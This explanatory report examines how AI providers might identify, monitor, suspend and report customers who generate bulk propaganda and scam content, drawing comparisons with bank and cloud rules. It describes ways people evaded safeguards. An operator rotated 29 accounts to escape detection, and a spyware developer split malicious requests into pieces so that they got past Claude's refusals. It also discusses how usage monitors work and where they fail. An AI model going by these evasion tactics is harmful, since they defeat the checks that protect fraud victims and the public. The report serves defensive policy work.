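| Who goes through the check | Every account holder | Customers who want certain products, features or models | Some users, on general triggers |
| Company details | Name, address, tax number | Name, address, documents; a tax or registration number on request | Name, address, registration number |
| Owners | Anyone with 25 percent or more, plus one person in control | No stated requirement | No stated requirement |
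| Sanctions | Screening against official lists | Possible "compliance or risk screening" | No stated step |
| Purpose | Yes, as part of a risk profile | Activities or intended use | No stated question |
| After a failed check | The bank may refuse or close the account | The customer keeps existing access | The customer can retry or ask for help |

Both companies may ask large customers more questions when they negotiate a contract, but an order for thousands of articles is too cheap to need one.

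The checks also cover only the provider's direct customers, so they miss anyone who uses another company's app or buys through a reseller. To vet these people, a provider would have to make its business customers run their own checks, or ask them to pass on names.

### Why the rules for computing power miss content

Egan and Heim adapted the bank's procedure for companies that rent enough computing power from a cloud provider to train an advanced AI model. In their scheme, the provider would identify the customer's directors, senior managers, board members and beneficial owners. It would ask for a general account of the project and, where relevant, look into anyone the customer sublets the computers to. It would also report high-risk customers, which might include companies with unclear funding, to the government.

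These checks would begin at a threshold of computing power, initially around the amount used to train models such as GPT-4. Few customers would reach it, and those that did could afford the paperwork, since GPT-4 had cost an estimated $50 million to train. Egan and Heim argued that checking the computing behind every AI model would burden the industry and collect too much information to be useful. Their proposal also excluded inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests.

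Content generation falls far below such a threshold. A common rule of thumb is that a model performs two arithmetic operations per token for each of its active parameters, the adjustable numbers it uses to process that token. Suppose that LKM, the French advertising agency, used a model with 100 billion active parameters. On the earlier cost estimate, its 8,913 articles took about 39 million tokens of input and output:

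- 2 × 100 billion × 39 million ≈ 8 × 10¹⁸ operations.

Outsiders estimate that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly 2.5 million times as many. LKM could have ordered more than 20 billion articles before reaching the threshold.

Egan and Heim concede that a customer's stated purpose is hard to verify. When customers train models, they suggest, a cloud company could look for clues in the chips a customer rents, the way the chips are connected and the hours of use, without reading the customer's data. Orders for content offer no comparable clues, because a retailer writing a catalogue and a propagandist filling a website can send the same kind of request to the same model. A provider would probably have to read some of the text to tell them apart.

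In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a wider rule for cloud companies. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would require American companies that rent out computing infrastructure to verify the identity of their foreign customers.

Under the text in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, a cloud company would first establish whether the customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons, a category that includes American companies and permanent residents. If they all were, the company could stop there. It would therefore have to ask every customer some questions to find the foreign ones.

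Foreign customers would give their names, addresses, e-mail addresses, telephone numbers, payment methods and the places where they planned to use the service. A company would also name its owners, using the same 25 percent ownership threshold as banks. The minimum information does not include the purpose of the account. The cloud company would verify the information before opening an account, even for a free trial, and log the IP addresses the customer later connected from. Foreign resellers would have to run similar checks on their own customers.

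The rule would probably not apply to most bulk content, because it covers services on which customers can install and run software of their choice, such as rented servers. Someone who sends prompts to Claude through an API is using a program that Anthropic chose and installed. If LKM had rented American servers for its 70 websites, the rule might still have applied, but the hosting company rather than the AI provider would have had to identify LKM.

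The proposal was also mainly about hacking. It defines malicious cyber activity as an attempt to compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of computer systems or the information on them. Publishing false news under an invented byline does not fit that definition. A separate part of the proposal, on reporting the training of large AI models, includes disinformation among the harms that such a model might assist. But the duty to report would arise when a foreign customer trained the model, not when somebody ordered articles from it.

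The i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, objected that the definition of covered services had no coherent scope. It also wanted clearer standards for a "risk-based" identification programme, and argued that the proposal did not account for who has access to customer information. This last objection would apply at least as strongly to AI, where customers often order content through an app company or a reseller rather than directly from the provider.

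The Department of Commerce does not appear to have put the proposal into force. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* records no step after the consultation closed on April 29, 2024, and gives the status as "processing consultation". AGORA, using a copy collected in March 2025, also lists the rule as proposed but not enacted. President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind the proposal, the order on AI, in January 2025.

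The Bureau has since turned to export controls. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule, in force since November 19, 2026, about data centres that serve companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre will provide such companies with computing power equivalent to more than about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

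This reverses part of a policy that the law firm Wiley Rein, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces to a 2009 opinion that providing computing power through the cloud fell outside export controls. Data centre operators now have a strong reason to find out where a large customer's parent company is based. But they do not have to find out what the customer produces, and a content farm is unlikely to need hundreds of advanced chips.

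### China's real-name rule

China already requires companies to verify the real identity of anyone who uses their services to generate or alter text, images, audio or video with AI. Under its provisions on "deep synthesis", in force since January 2023, a company can verify a user through a mobile phone number, a national identity card, an organisation's official registration code or the state's online identity system. It may not let an unverified user publish anything through the service.

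Chinese phone companies already register numbers to named people, so a service can identify most individuals by sending a code to their phones. This makes it fairly easy to check every customer. The same method would be much less effective in a country where people can buy anonymous SIM cards.

The duty is narrower than a bank's. The service must establish who the user is, but it does not have to trace a company's owners or ask why the company wants ten thousand articles. The duty falls on the company that serves the user. The provisions treat businesses that supply only the underlying technology as a separate category, so a developer whose model runs in another company's app may still not learn who the app's users are.

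A real-name rule can help the police find a dissident as much as a fraudster. It offers little protection against propaganda that the authorities support. In the campaign against Sanae Takaichi, the user with links to Chinese law enforcement described Chinese models running on the operators' own machines, where no outside provider could check who was using them.

### Bills in the United States

American lawmakers recently proposed a narrower identity check in the GUARD Act, which would make people prove their age before using an AI chatbot. International Business Times UK's *What Is GUARD Act?* explains that ticking a box or typing a date of birth would not be enough, and that the bill defines chatbots broadly enough to include customer support systems. However, an age check does not have to establish a person's name, and most propagandists are old enough to pass one.

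Another bill, on distillation, would direct the government to identify Chinese and Russian entities that improperly copy American models' answers and to consider sanctions against them, according to Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026). Officials would presumably need providers' records to identify these entities. In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, Maldonado (2026) supports action against large-scale copying but wants Congress to avoid discouraging legitimate research. Researchers also collect model answers in bulk, so a provider that looked only at order size could mistake them for copiers.

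Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists a bill on verifying advertisers' identities and detecting fraudulent advertisements. An identity check could affect a scam like "Date Bait", which found its victims through paid advertising. The check would happen when the scammers bought the advertisements, regardless of which model had written them.

None of these three bills would make an AI provider identify a business that orders articles in bulk. China's rule would, but only by name and registration code.

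### The agency and the lone operator

LKM would probably have passed any of the identity checks described here, because an established advertising agency can supply a legal name, an address and a registration number, and its manager can show a passport. Anthropic most needed to find the agency's clients, but it never identified them. A search for the beneficial owners would have produced another name or two, but not the names of the clients.

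Asking LKM what the content was for might have helped more. "Articles for our clients' websites" would have been true, but any honest agency could have said the same, so a reviewer would have needed to ask which clients and which websites. A full answer would have listed about 70 supposedly unrelated newsrooms. LKM could have lied, but Anthropic would then have had a written statement to compare with the prompts and the published articles.

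Banks do not normally go this far. FATF's 2016 guidance on correspondent banking, in which one bank handles payments for another, states that a bank need not do due diligence on its customer's customers. Many honest agencies also promise their clients confidentiality, and some would move to a provider that asked fewer questions.

A provider could ask the question only of agencies that produce news or political material, much as a bank reserves enhanced due diligence for risky customers. But the provider would first have to know that LKM was one of those agencies. A risk rating based on a sign-up form would have shown an advertising agency in France. Advertising is not an unusual business, and France is not a high-risk country. The articles would have been better evidence, but Anthropic could have seen them only after LKM had started work.

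The lone operator in Bangladesh would have had more trouble with an identity check. If each of the 29 accounts had required a different verified person, the operator could have verified one and would have needed borrowed, rented or forged identities for the other 28. Asking about purpose would have helped less, because a person working alone can describe almost anything as a news project and has no client to name.

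The rule would not have prevented the operator from generating the content, since a single account could easily have handled all of it. But Anthropic would have had every headline and false story on one account instead of spread across several. A ban would also have been harder to get around, since the operator would have needed a new identity to return.

OpenAI's limit of one verification per person would not achieve this, because it applies only to customers who go through verification. The operator could have left all 29 accounts unverified and used the models still available to them. To close that gap, a provider would have to verify every account that can generate text, however little the customer orders.

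## Monitoring how much a customer generates, and in what pattern

If Anthropic had limited the Bangladeshi operator to one account, all 3,300 headlines, stories and image prompts would have been in a single record. That record still might not have attracted attention, because a retailer that needs descriptions of forty thousand products orders twelve times as many items for each country it sells in. Providers can count many things besides the size of an order, and in the known cases size was often one of the weaker clues.

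### What a provider can count

To bill customers, a provider has to record each request, the model used, and the number of input and output tokens. Sign-up records also include a payment card, an e-mail address, perhaps a phone number, and the network address the customer connects from. The provider can compare these records to find accounts that share a card or phone number, without reading any of the content.

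Other counts require software or a person to examine the text. Software can check whether the customer keeps sending the same instructions with only the topic changed and whether each request is for the same number of items. It can also count how many invented people the customer writes as.

| Count | Needs the text? | Case where it might have helped | Honest customer with the same pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
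| Requests, tokens or spending | No | The dating-app studio's 2.36 million messages | A large shop's support chatbot |
| Accounts that share a card, phone number or network address | No | The Bangladeshi operator's 29 accounts, if they shared any of these | An agency with a separate account for each client |
| Repeated instructions | Yes | LKM's fixed page format and character counts | A retailer filling a catalogue |
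| Fixed batch sizes | Yes | The Kenyan marketer's sets of 50 posts | An advertiser testing 50 versions of one advertisement |
| Personas per customer | Yes | The dating-app studio's 4,700 characters | A game studio writing minor characters |

Every pattern in the table can have an innocent explanation, so a provider would usually need to find several together before it had much reason to suspect a customer.

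### Limits that rise with spending

Providers already sort their API customers by volume. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, customers on its Start tier can spend up to $500 a month, those on Build $1,000 and those on Scale $200,000. Above that, customers negotiate their own limits. New customers may begin on an Evaluation tier with lower limits, which Anthropic describes as part of its effort to prevent fraud and abuse. The limits rise automatically as the customer builds a usage history.

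OpenAI also moves customers up automatically. OpenAI's *Rate limits* lists three paid tiers, Build, Launch and Grow, which depend on how much credit a customer has bought in total. Google adds a waiting period for its Gemini models. A customer reaches the second paid tier after paying $100 and waiting three days from the first payment, and the third after paying $1,000 and waiting 30 days.

These rules make it harder for someone with a stolen card to run up a large bill before the card's owner notices, but they would hardly have slowed LKM. By the earlier estimate, its 8,913 articles would cost about $201 on Claude Sonnet 5.5, well under the Start tier's monthly cap. Anthropic's lowest standard limit for that model is 400,000 output tokens a minute, so LKM could have generated all the articles in about 39 minutes. It could also have submitted them as a single batch, because Anthropic accepts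 up to 100,000 requests per batch. Google limits spending on its first paid tier to $10 every ten minutes, so an order of the same value would have taken less than three and a half hours there.

Banks ask more questions of customers they consider risky, but usage tiers give a higher limit to customers who pay reliably, and nobody has to ask what the content is for. The limits also apply to each organisation separately, so someone who opened 29 organisations on Anthropic's Start tier could spend $14,500 a month instead of $500.

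### Cash reports and structuring

American banks both apply a fixed threshold and search for suspicious patterns. *Filing obligations for reports of transactions in currency*, a federal regulation in the eCFR, requires a bank to report every cash transaction of more than $10,000, whether or not it suspects anything. The bank adds up the cash that a person pays in, or takes out, during one business day.

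Banks must use judgement to decide when to file a suspicious activity report. They must file this confidential report when, for example, they have reason to suspect that someone has arranged transactions totalling at least $5,000 to avoid the cash reports. FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025) defines this offence, called structuring, to cover cash transactions of any amount, on one or more days and at one or more institutions, if the person's purpose is to evade the reporting rule. Someone who splits $18,000 into two deposits of $9,000 for that reason breaks the law, but a shop that deposits the $9,000 in cash it takes in every week does not.

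Banks find that distinction hard to apply, and many have reported customers only for staying close to the threshold. In October 2025, FinCEN and the main banking regulators told banks that amounts near $10,000 do not by themselves require a report. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Streamlines SAR Guidance* reports that John Hurley, a senior Treasury official, called it inefficient and unnecessary to spend time and money reporting legitimate businesses for possible structuring.

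The cash threshold dates from 1970, and in July 2026 lawmakers of both parties pressed FinCEN's director to raise it (Roland, 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*). A bill in the U.S. Congress would set it at $30,000. In some places, however, FinCEN has lowered the threshold. A September order requires certain money services businesses in eight Texas and New Mexico counties to report cash transactions between $1,000 and $10,000 until March 2027, according to Orrick's *FinCEN reissues geographic targeting order for money services businesses along southwest border* (2026). The first version of the order set the threshold at $200. Six months later, FinCEN raised it to $1,000 to reduce the burden on legitimate businesses, according to *FinCEN Expands Southwest Border GTO, Raises Reporting Threshold*.

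A provider could set a temporary local threshold, for instance by reviewing anyone who orders more than a few hundred political posts about Kenya in the two months before the 2027 election. This would affect far fewer customers than a permanent worldwide threshold, but the provider would need software to identify the subject of each order.

The general cash threshold would be harder to copy. Most people rarely deposit $10,000 in cash, so the rule affects few of them, but API customers routinely order large amounts of text. It is also unclear what the threshold should measure. By the earlier estimates, LKM's articles would cost $10 on Claude Haiku 5.5 and $201 on Claude Sonnet 5.5, so a $100 spending threshold would catch a customer who used Sonnet but miss one who generated the same number of articles with Haiku. A token threshold would avoid that problem, but token counts vary between languages.

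Anthropic says that the Bangladeshi operator rotated through 29 accounts to evade platform limits and detection. This closely resembles structuring, although splitting an order for text among several accounts is not a crime, as splitting a cash deposit can be. Even if a law made it one, prosecutors would still have to prove the customer's purpose, since an advertising agency may split its orders just to keep its clients' invoices separate.

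### Two operations in numbers

The Bangladeshi operator's output across 29 accounts averaged about 114 items over the life of each account, fewer than a small online shop could order in an afternoon.

The dating-app studio's volume was far larger, at 2.36 million messages in two weeks. That averages about 117 a minute, or five million a month. A single customer sending that much would stand out among most companies' chatbots, but the rate is well under the 1,000 requests a minute that Anthropic allows in its lowest standard limits, so the rate limits would not have interrupted the studio.

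The studio also used what Anthropic calls a "fleet of throwaway organizations", but Anthropic does not say how many there were. If there were 100, each would have sent slightly more than one message a minute, a plausible rate for a medium-sized shop's support chatbot. The total volume would stand out only after someone had linked the organisations.

Spending would have been an even less reliable guide. Suppose each message used 1,000 tokens of input and 50 of output. At current prices, the two weeks of messages would cost about $5,900 on Claude Sonnet 5.5 but only $295 on Claude Haiku 5.5. The studio used earlier models, so these figures are not estimates of its bill, but they suggest that a customer could now talk to 25,000 people for less than the monthly cap on Anthropic's Start tier.

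### How many alerts would be right

Even a good detection system can produce mostly false alarms if few customers are abusive. Suppose a provider has 10,000 bulk customers, of whom 20 are abusive, and its system flags 90 percent of the abusive customers and 1 percent of the honest ones. It would flag 18 abusive customers and about 100 honest ones.

- Correct alerts: 20 × 0.90 = 18.
- False alerts: 9,980 × 0.01 ≈ 100.
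- Share of alerts that are correct: 18 ÷ 118 ≈ 15 percent.

In general, if p is the share of customers who are abusive, d is the share of abusive customers that the system flags and f is the share of honest customers that it flags:

share of alerts that are correct = (p × d) ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

The result depends heavily on f, the false-alarm rate. This table changes only that number:

| False-alarm rate | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share correct |
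|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18 | 499 | 3% |
| 1% | 18 | 100 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 18 | 10 | 64% |
| 0.01% | 18 | 1 | 95% |

Catching more abusive customers improves the accuracy of alerts much less than flagging fewer honest ones. If the system caught all 20 abusive customers and still flagged 1 percent of honest customers, the share of correct alerts would rise only from 15 to 17 percent. If it caught just half of the abusive customers but flagged only one honest customer in a thousand, about 50 percent of its alerts would be correct. A provider therefore has good reason to look for patterns that honest customers rarely show, even if many abusive customers don't show them either. High volume is a poor signal because honest customers often show it too.

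A small team could review 118 accounts by hand. Banning them all automatically would cut off 100 honest businesses to stop 18 abusive ones. If reviewers instead confirmed 90 percent of the abusive accounts and cleared 95 percent of the honest ones, they would decide against about 16 abusive customers and five honest ones, and 76 percent of those decisions would be correct. The reviewers would need evidence that the automated system had not used, because if they looked only at the same volume figures, they would probably make many of the same mistakes.

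False alarms also accumulate. If the provider ran the check every month and the errors were independent, about 11 percent of honest customers would set off at least one alert in a year. In practice, the errors would probably fall on the same customers repeatedly, because a busy translation company generates a lot of text every month. Fewer customers would then be affected, but each would be flagged more often.

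The real proportions are unknown, but one of Anthropic's searches gives some indication. The company looked for biological research in 30 days of activity that it associated with institutions of adversarial states. It found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A search based only on order size would presumably find an even larger share of innocent work, because Anthropic had started from institutions that it already considered worrying.

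### What one exchange leaves out

A content filter usually checks one exchange at a time, and such a check could not have exposed the fraud in the dating apps. The studio instructed the personas never to reveal they were automated and to deflect requests for video calls, but an honest role-play app might also tell a model to stay in character.

The rest of the business made the deception much clearer. The studio's software generated fake likes and visitors, and tracked which users had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot. Because the studio had also built the apps with Claude, a reviewer who could connect the programming work with the flirtatious messages would have had a good idea what the messages were for. Anthropic banned the accounts of the studio's employees along with the throwaway organisations, but does not say whether it found the operation through this connection.

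The Kenyan marketer's case is different because the user applied the same template to politicians and retail brands. A filter for political material would have flagged the posts about electricity prices but passed the ones for retail brands, while a search for sets of 50 posts would have flagged both. A reviewer who read the whole account could see that the user was producing fake public enthusiasm on request for more than one kind of customer.

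OpenAI uses the term "gray zone" for requests that could be innocent or abusive, such as translating a text or creating a website. It says a meaningful share of the abuse it finds involves such requests, and that it looks for patterns of behaviour instead of judging isolated exchanges.

Splitting a task into small parts can also get it past a model's own refusals. An Iranian spyware developer used free Claude accounts in 16 organisations. Anthropic reports that Claude refused nine out of ten plainly malicious requests, but that its safeguards worked less consistently when the developer broke the work into smaller pieces across several sessions.

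*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) studies this tactic with tests in which an attacker asks for help with many harmless-looking parts of a dangerous task. The split requests were effective, and the researchers recommend stateful defences, which keep track of earlier requests instead of judging each one alone. Their tests concern dangerous technical tasks. Propaganda would be harder for a stateful defence to detect, because fifty posts about electricity prices do not add up to forbidden knowledge, and the defence would have to recognise that one person was pretending to be fifty.

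### Linking accounts

A stateful defence that follows only one account would still miss an operator who uses 29 accounts. To link accounts, a provider can start with its billing and security records. OpenAI found a group of Korean-language accounts used to develop malware, many of them active during the same narrow periods. Each account seemed to be used for one kind of task, such as converting browser extensions or setting up private networks. In another case, a person registered a ChatGPT account with an e-mail address reportedly also used to send phishing messages.

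Timing is weak evidence by itself, since the staff of any office are active at the same hours. A careful group may also leave no technical link between its accounts. Anthropic investigated an influence operation aligned with the People's Mojahedin, an Iranian opposition group. The operation's members did not share account infrastructure or show visible signs of coordination, but they used the same AI agent platform. Anthropic found the same playbook across all their workspaces, stored in long-term memory files that listed banned words, approved sources and ways to avoid detection. Billing records alone would probably not have revealed this.

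Shared instructions are a useful clue, but they can mislead. Suppose thousands of shops install the same plug-in for writing product descriptions, and each shop pays for its own API account. The provider would receive identical instructions from thousands of unrelated customers. Before using templates as evidence, it would have to identify and exclude those from popular software. An unusual template that appeared on only 29 accounts would then be much more suspicious, especially if the accounts were all new.

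After finding the Bangladeshi operator, Anthropic built detections around the operation's "behavioral signatures" because it expected the operator to return. Anthropic does not say what these signatures are. The split into 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image prompts would be an obvious candidate, but the operator could change those numbers by editing a line or two of the script.

Linked accounts are not necessarily all abusive. Anthropic connected nine accounts to a group of Russia-based freelancers who were developing software for a swarm of military drones. Eight had been used only for ordinary freelance work. If a provider treats every linked account as abusive, an abusive customer's colleagues, clients or housemates can lose access.

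Account-level analysis can also help when a customer uses only one account, as LKM did. Each of LKM's requests could have come from an honest news site, but across thousands of requests it was writing for about 70 newsrooms, using invented reporters, and giving the same story opposite political slants. Few honest customers would do all three. Anthropic does not say what first drew its attention to the account, but software that compared a customer's articles could have found the opposite slants without outside help.

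### Analysing use without reading every conversation

This kind of analysis requires a provider to process a great deal of private text. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's partial solution. A model extracts basic facts about each conversation, such as its topic and language. Software groups similar conversations, and the model writes a title and summary for each group, leaving out private details. Analysts can study the groups without reading the conversations, and groups with too few separate accounts or conversations do not appear.

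In September 2024, Anthropic used Clio to identify a network of automated accounts that used similarly structured prompts to produce spam for search engines. Anthropic removed the accounts because the pattern across them broke its rules, even though no single conversation did. The case is similar to the problem of bulk content and shows that grouping conversations can reveal coordination that a filter would miss.

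The minimum group size protects individuals, but it could also hide a small operation. LKM, the Malaysian election platform and the Kenyan marketer each had one account. Unless their conversations were grouped with many other people's, a report that left out small groups would not show them. To ban anyone, staff must also be able to trace a suspicious group back to its accounts, which removes some of the anonymity.

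Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose stronger privacy protection in *Urania*, using differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one conversation would barely change the results. This suits a company that wants to know what people use its chatbot for. But if the guarantee covered everything a customer had written, it would by design make a single customer such as LKM almost impossible to pick out.

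*Monitoring Computer Use via Hierarchical Summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes an approach better suited to enforcement. A model summarises each interaction and then summarises the summaries, so a reviewer can recognise harms made up of many harmless-looking actions, such as a click farm. For LKM, a summary of the whole account might have mentioned dozens of news sites and opposite versions of the same stories. A human reviewer could have learned that without reading 8,913 articles.

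Such monitoring need not cost much. On the earlier estimate, LKM's work used about 39 million tokens of input and output. At Anthropic's customer prices, Claude Haiku 5.5 could read all of it for about $4, or 2 percent of the $201 bill on Claude Sonnet 5.5. If LKM had used Haiku to write the articles for $10, the same check would have added almost 40 percent to the bill. Human review of the resulting alerts would cost extra.

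### Zero data retention

Under zero data retention, a provider does not store a customer's prompts and outputs. A hospital or law firm may want this because the provider cannot leak text it no longer has or hand it over to a court. But zero data retention also removes much of the evidence needed for account-level analysis.

With zero retention, the provider still knows from billing how many tokens the customer uses and when, and it can run a filter while processing a request. But after it has discarded the text, it cannot compare Monday's articles with Friday's. A later tip is also less useful. When All Eyes on Wagner sent its tip about the radio operation, Anthropic could examine what the customer had produced. With zero retention, it might have found only the customer's name and billing records.

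Anthropic has described a platform that used a zero-data-retention service to conceal content, although its developers also used accounts outside that service. The platform served dozens of life-science researchers in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. In May 2026, Anthropic's biological safety filter blocked a request from the platform for help with a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic banned the accounts it had found, but the operator regained access within days, and the researchers continued to reach Claude through partners with zero-retention arrangements.

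The filter worked in this case because the request itself was alarming. Anthropic concluded that safe access to its models for advanced biology will require signals about accounts and institutions, as well as the "rudimentary observability" that comes from keeping data. The argument is at least as strong for bulk content, because a single request may contain nothing for a filter to block.

Ending zero retention for everyone would expose many honest customers' confidential work to leaks and legal demands. A provider could instead store a few facts about each request, such as the number of items, the language and a coded fingerprint of the instructions, and then delete the text. Matching fingerprints would reveal that 29 accounts were running the same script, but not what the script produced. The provider would still miss that LKM was giving one story opposite slants, because detecting that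 requires comparing the meaning of the articles. Some customers would object that a fingerprint of a confidential prompt is still a record of it.

A provider could also offer zero retention only to customers who have passed a thorough identity check and explained why they need it. A hospital could probably meet both conditions. The provider would then rely on what it learned at the start, because it would have little way to notice if the customer later began to resell access or produce something else.

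## Suspending customers and reporting them

Suppose a provider's software flags an advertising agency for using one account to generate hundreds of news articles for sites with no stated connection to each other. The agency might be another LKM, or it might work for a chain of local papers that share stories. The provider's mildest option is to ask which sites the articles are for. An honest agency can probably answer within a day, but the question would also alert a dishonest agency that the provider is checking on it, and it may take its work elsewhere.

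The provider could then demand identification, which would be a bigger obstacle for a lone operator with 29 accounts than for a registered company. It could also lower the account's limit while it investigates. At 100 articles a day, LKM would have needed about three months for its 8,913 articles, while a retailer with 40,000 products would need more than a year. A provider could therefore hardly keep an honest customer on that limit for long.

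Suspension stops all the customer's work but is easy to reverse. While it lasts, a shop whose support chatbot runs on the model would have no chatbot. A ban lasts unless the customer wins an appeal, and it can cover a whole organisation. When Anthropic removed the accounts of LKM, the Kenyan marketer and the radio operation in Bangui, it also removed the organisations behind them, which made it harder for a colleague to carry on. Banning a whole organisation can also badly hurt an honest company. *Anthropic Bans Can Hit Teams, APIs, and Billing Separately*, a developer's blog post on dev.to, warns that a business can lose Claude for all its staff at once, and that its billing and its route to an appeal may not change at the same time.

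Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists warnings, suspensions and terminations as possible penalties. It gives figures only for bans, so outsiders cannot tell how often the company tries a milder penalty first.

### How a bank reports a customer

A bank with similar doubts has a legal procedure to follow. Under eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, an American bank must file a suspicious activity report (SAR) on activity worth at least $5,000 if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" any of the following:

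- The money comes from crime, or the customer is trying to disguise where it came from.
- The customer has arranged the transaction to evade the banking rules.
- The transaction has no apparent lawful purpose or is out of character for the customer, and the bank can find no reasonable explanation after examining the facts.

The words "reason to suspect" also cover what the bank ought to have noticed, so it cannot excuse itself by not looking.

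If a translation agency cannot explain a $2 million transfer from a mining company, the bank has 30 days from first noticing the facts to send a report to FinCEN. It may take another 30 days if it has not identified a suspect. If a laundering scheme is still running, the bank must also immediately phone the police or another suitable authority. It must keep the report and supporting documents for five years. The rule does not require the bank to close the account.

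The agency must not find out about the report. Bank staff may not disclose it, and if they receive a subpoena for it, they must refuse and notify FinCEN. FinCEN's *Cross-Border Information Sharing by Financial Institutions and SAR Confidentiality* (2025) explains that a bank also may not reveal that it has filed no report. If banks could say so whenever it was true, their silence in other cases would reveal that a report existed. The law protects the bank from liability for making the report and for not telling the customer about it.

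Banks can still share transactions, ownership details, IP addresses and alerts from their monitoring software with each other, as long as nothing they share reveals whether anyone filed a report. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act gives them a safe harbour from liability if they meet set conditions. According to FinCEN's *Section 314(b) Fact Sheet*, a bank that sees more of a customer's activity through sharing may also decide that no report is necessary. Only financial institutions with anti-money-laundering duties, and their associations, can use this protection, so AI providers cannot.

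Parts of this procedure would be hard to copy. LKM's order was too cheap to reach a $5,000 threshold. Checking whether a transaction is out of character for the customer would be more useful, but a provider can do that only if it has asked what the customer does.

Whether to report a customer also depends on the type of misuse. "Date Bait" was fraud, which is a crime almost everywhere, but propaganda might be lawful speech, and the authorities who received a report on it might have a political interest in the author. The operator in Bangladesh promoted a party that had lost power, so a compulsory report to the country's police would have revealed an opponent's identity to the new government. In other cases the customer worked for the state. Anthropic linked influence operations to officials or institutions in Russia, Iran and the United Arab Emirates, and reporting those customers to their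 own governments would have achieved nothing.

### Complaints to cloud companies

Cloud companies rely on an acceptable-use policy, the contract terms that list what a customer may not do with a service. The policy of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, forbids spam, among other things, and lets the company investigate a suspected violation and disable the content. AWS may consider what a customer does to prevent or remove prohibited material when deciding whether that customer has broken the rules, so an app company has a better case if it polices its own users.

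Much of the evidence comes from outsiders. Anyone can use a form to report an objectionable web page to the AWS Trust & Safety team, giving its address and a short explanation, or a timestamp if it is a video. Under AWS's service terms, the company then notifies the customer, who has two business days to remove the material before AWS may remove it or suspend the service.

Google e-mails a warning to the owner of a cloud project and may suspend the project if nobody replies in time. The warning goes to the address used to create the project, so it could easily reach someone who has since left the company. In a security emergency, Google may suspend the project without warning. Its acceptable-use policy also binds resellers and requires customers not to let third parties misuse the service.

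A system based on complaints works less well for generated text than for websites, because a reader can look up which company hosts a website but usually cannot tell which model wrote its articles. Two days' notice also suits web hosts better, since they can still take a page down when the time is up. An AI provider cannot recall an article it has already delivered, and in two days LKM could have generated its whole output many times over. The company that hosted LKM's sites could have taken all 70 offline, although LKM might then have moved them to another host.

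Two days' notice would still suit some of an AI provider's customers. If a retailer's chatbot breaks a labelling rule, for instance, waiting does little harm compared with cutting off the retailer's customers. A provider could give notice by default and make an exception when an account is rapidly producing fraudulent messages or fake news, much as Google does for security emergencies.

### What AI companies tell each other

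AI companies share information voluntarily, as OpenAI did with its tip about the Kenyan marketer. They also receive tips from researchers, such as the one from All Eyes on Wagner about the radio operation. Anthropic does not say what either tip contained, or how long it took to find and ban the accounts.

Anthropic shares technical traces, called indicators, that other companies can search for. For LKM, these included websites, the matching X accounts and an identifier that tied the sites to a single deployment. For the Malaysian election platform, they included hosting addresses and code repositories. A social network can use such indicators to look for the fake accounts itself.

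Anthropic writes at the start of its report that it shared intelligence with authorities where appropriate. In its accounts of the nine influence operations, it mentions industry partners, researchers and social platforms, but no referral to the police or a regulator. It may have made some referrals without publishing them.

A shared list of banned customers would be riskier than a shared list of indicators. If one provider banned an honest agency by mistake and the others copied the decision, the agency could lose access to every major model within a day. Banks avoid part of this problem because they are allowed to exchange the facts behind a report but not to reveal that they filed one. The rule is meant to keep reports secret, but it also leaves each bank to judge the customer for itself. AI companies could likewise share the script, the websites and the payment details without saying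 whether they banned the customer.

### Laws on reporting misuse

US law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Anthropic made 15,079 such reports in the first half of 2026, 12,614 of them after matching files against known images. No federal law requires similar reports about influence operations, and legislators have concentrated on other harms.

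The main test of a wider duty is a lawsuit over a mass shooting. In June 2025, OpenAI banned a ChatGPT account over conversations about gun violence but did not tell the police. Eight months later, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The province and the local school board sued OpenAI in September 2026. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026) points out that no court has ever held an AI company to the duty the plaintiffs rely on.

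According to *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯* (정, 2026), a column by a South Korean lawyer, OpenAI says the conversations justified a ban but did not meet its higher internal threshold for telling the police. 정 writes that a company risks a negligence claim if it stays silent and a claim that it breached the user's privacy if it reports. He or she recommends that companies settle in advance who decides and on what grounds, such as how specific the threat is, whether it has an identifiable target and how soon it might happen. Companies should also keep a tamper-proof record of each decision, according to the column.

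Threats to life are a much stronger reason to tell the police than fake news articles are, but similar criteria could work for fraud. A provider could ask whether it can identify victims, whether they are already paying and whether the scam is still running. "Date Bait" would have met at least the last two criteria.

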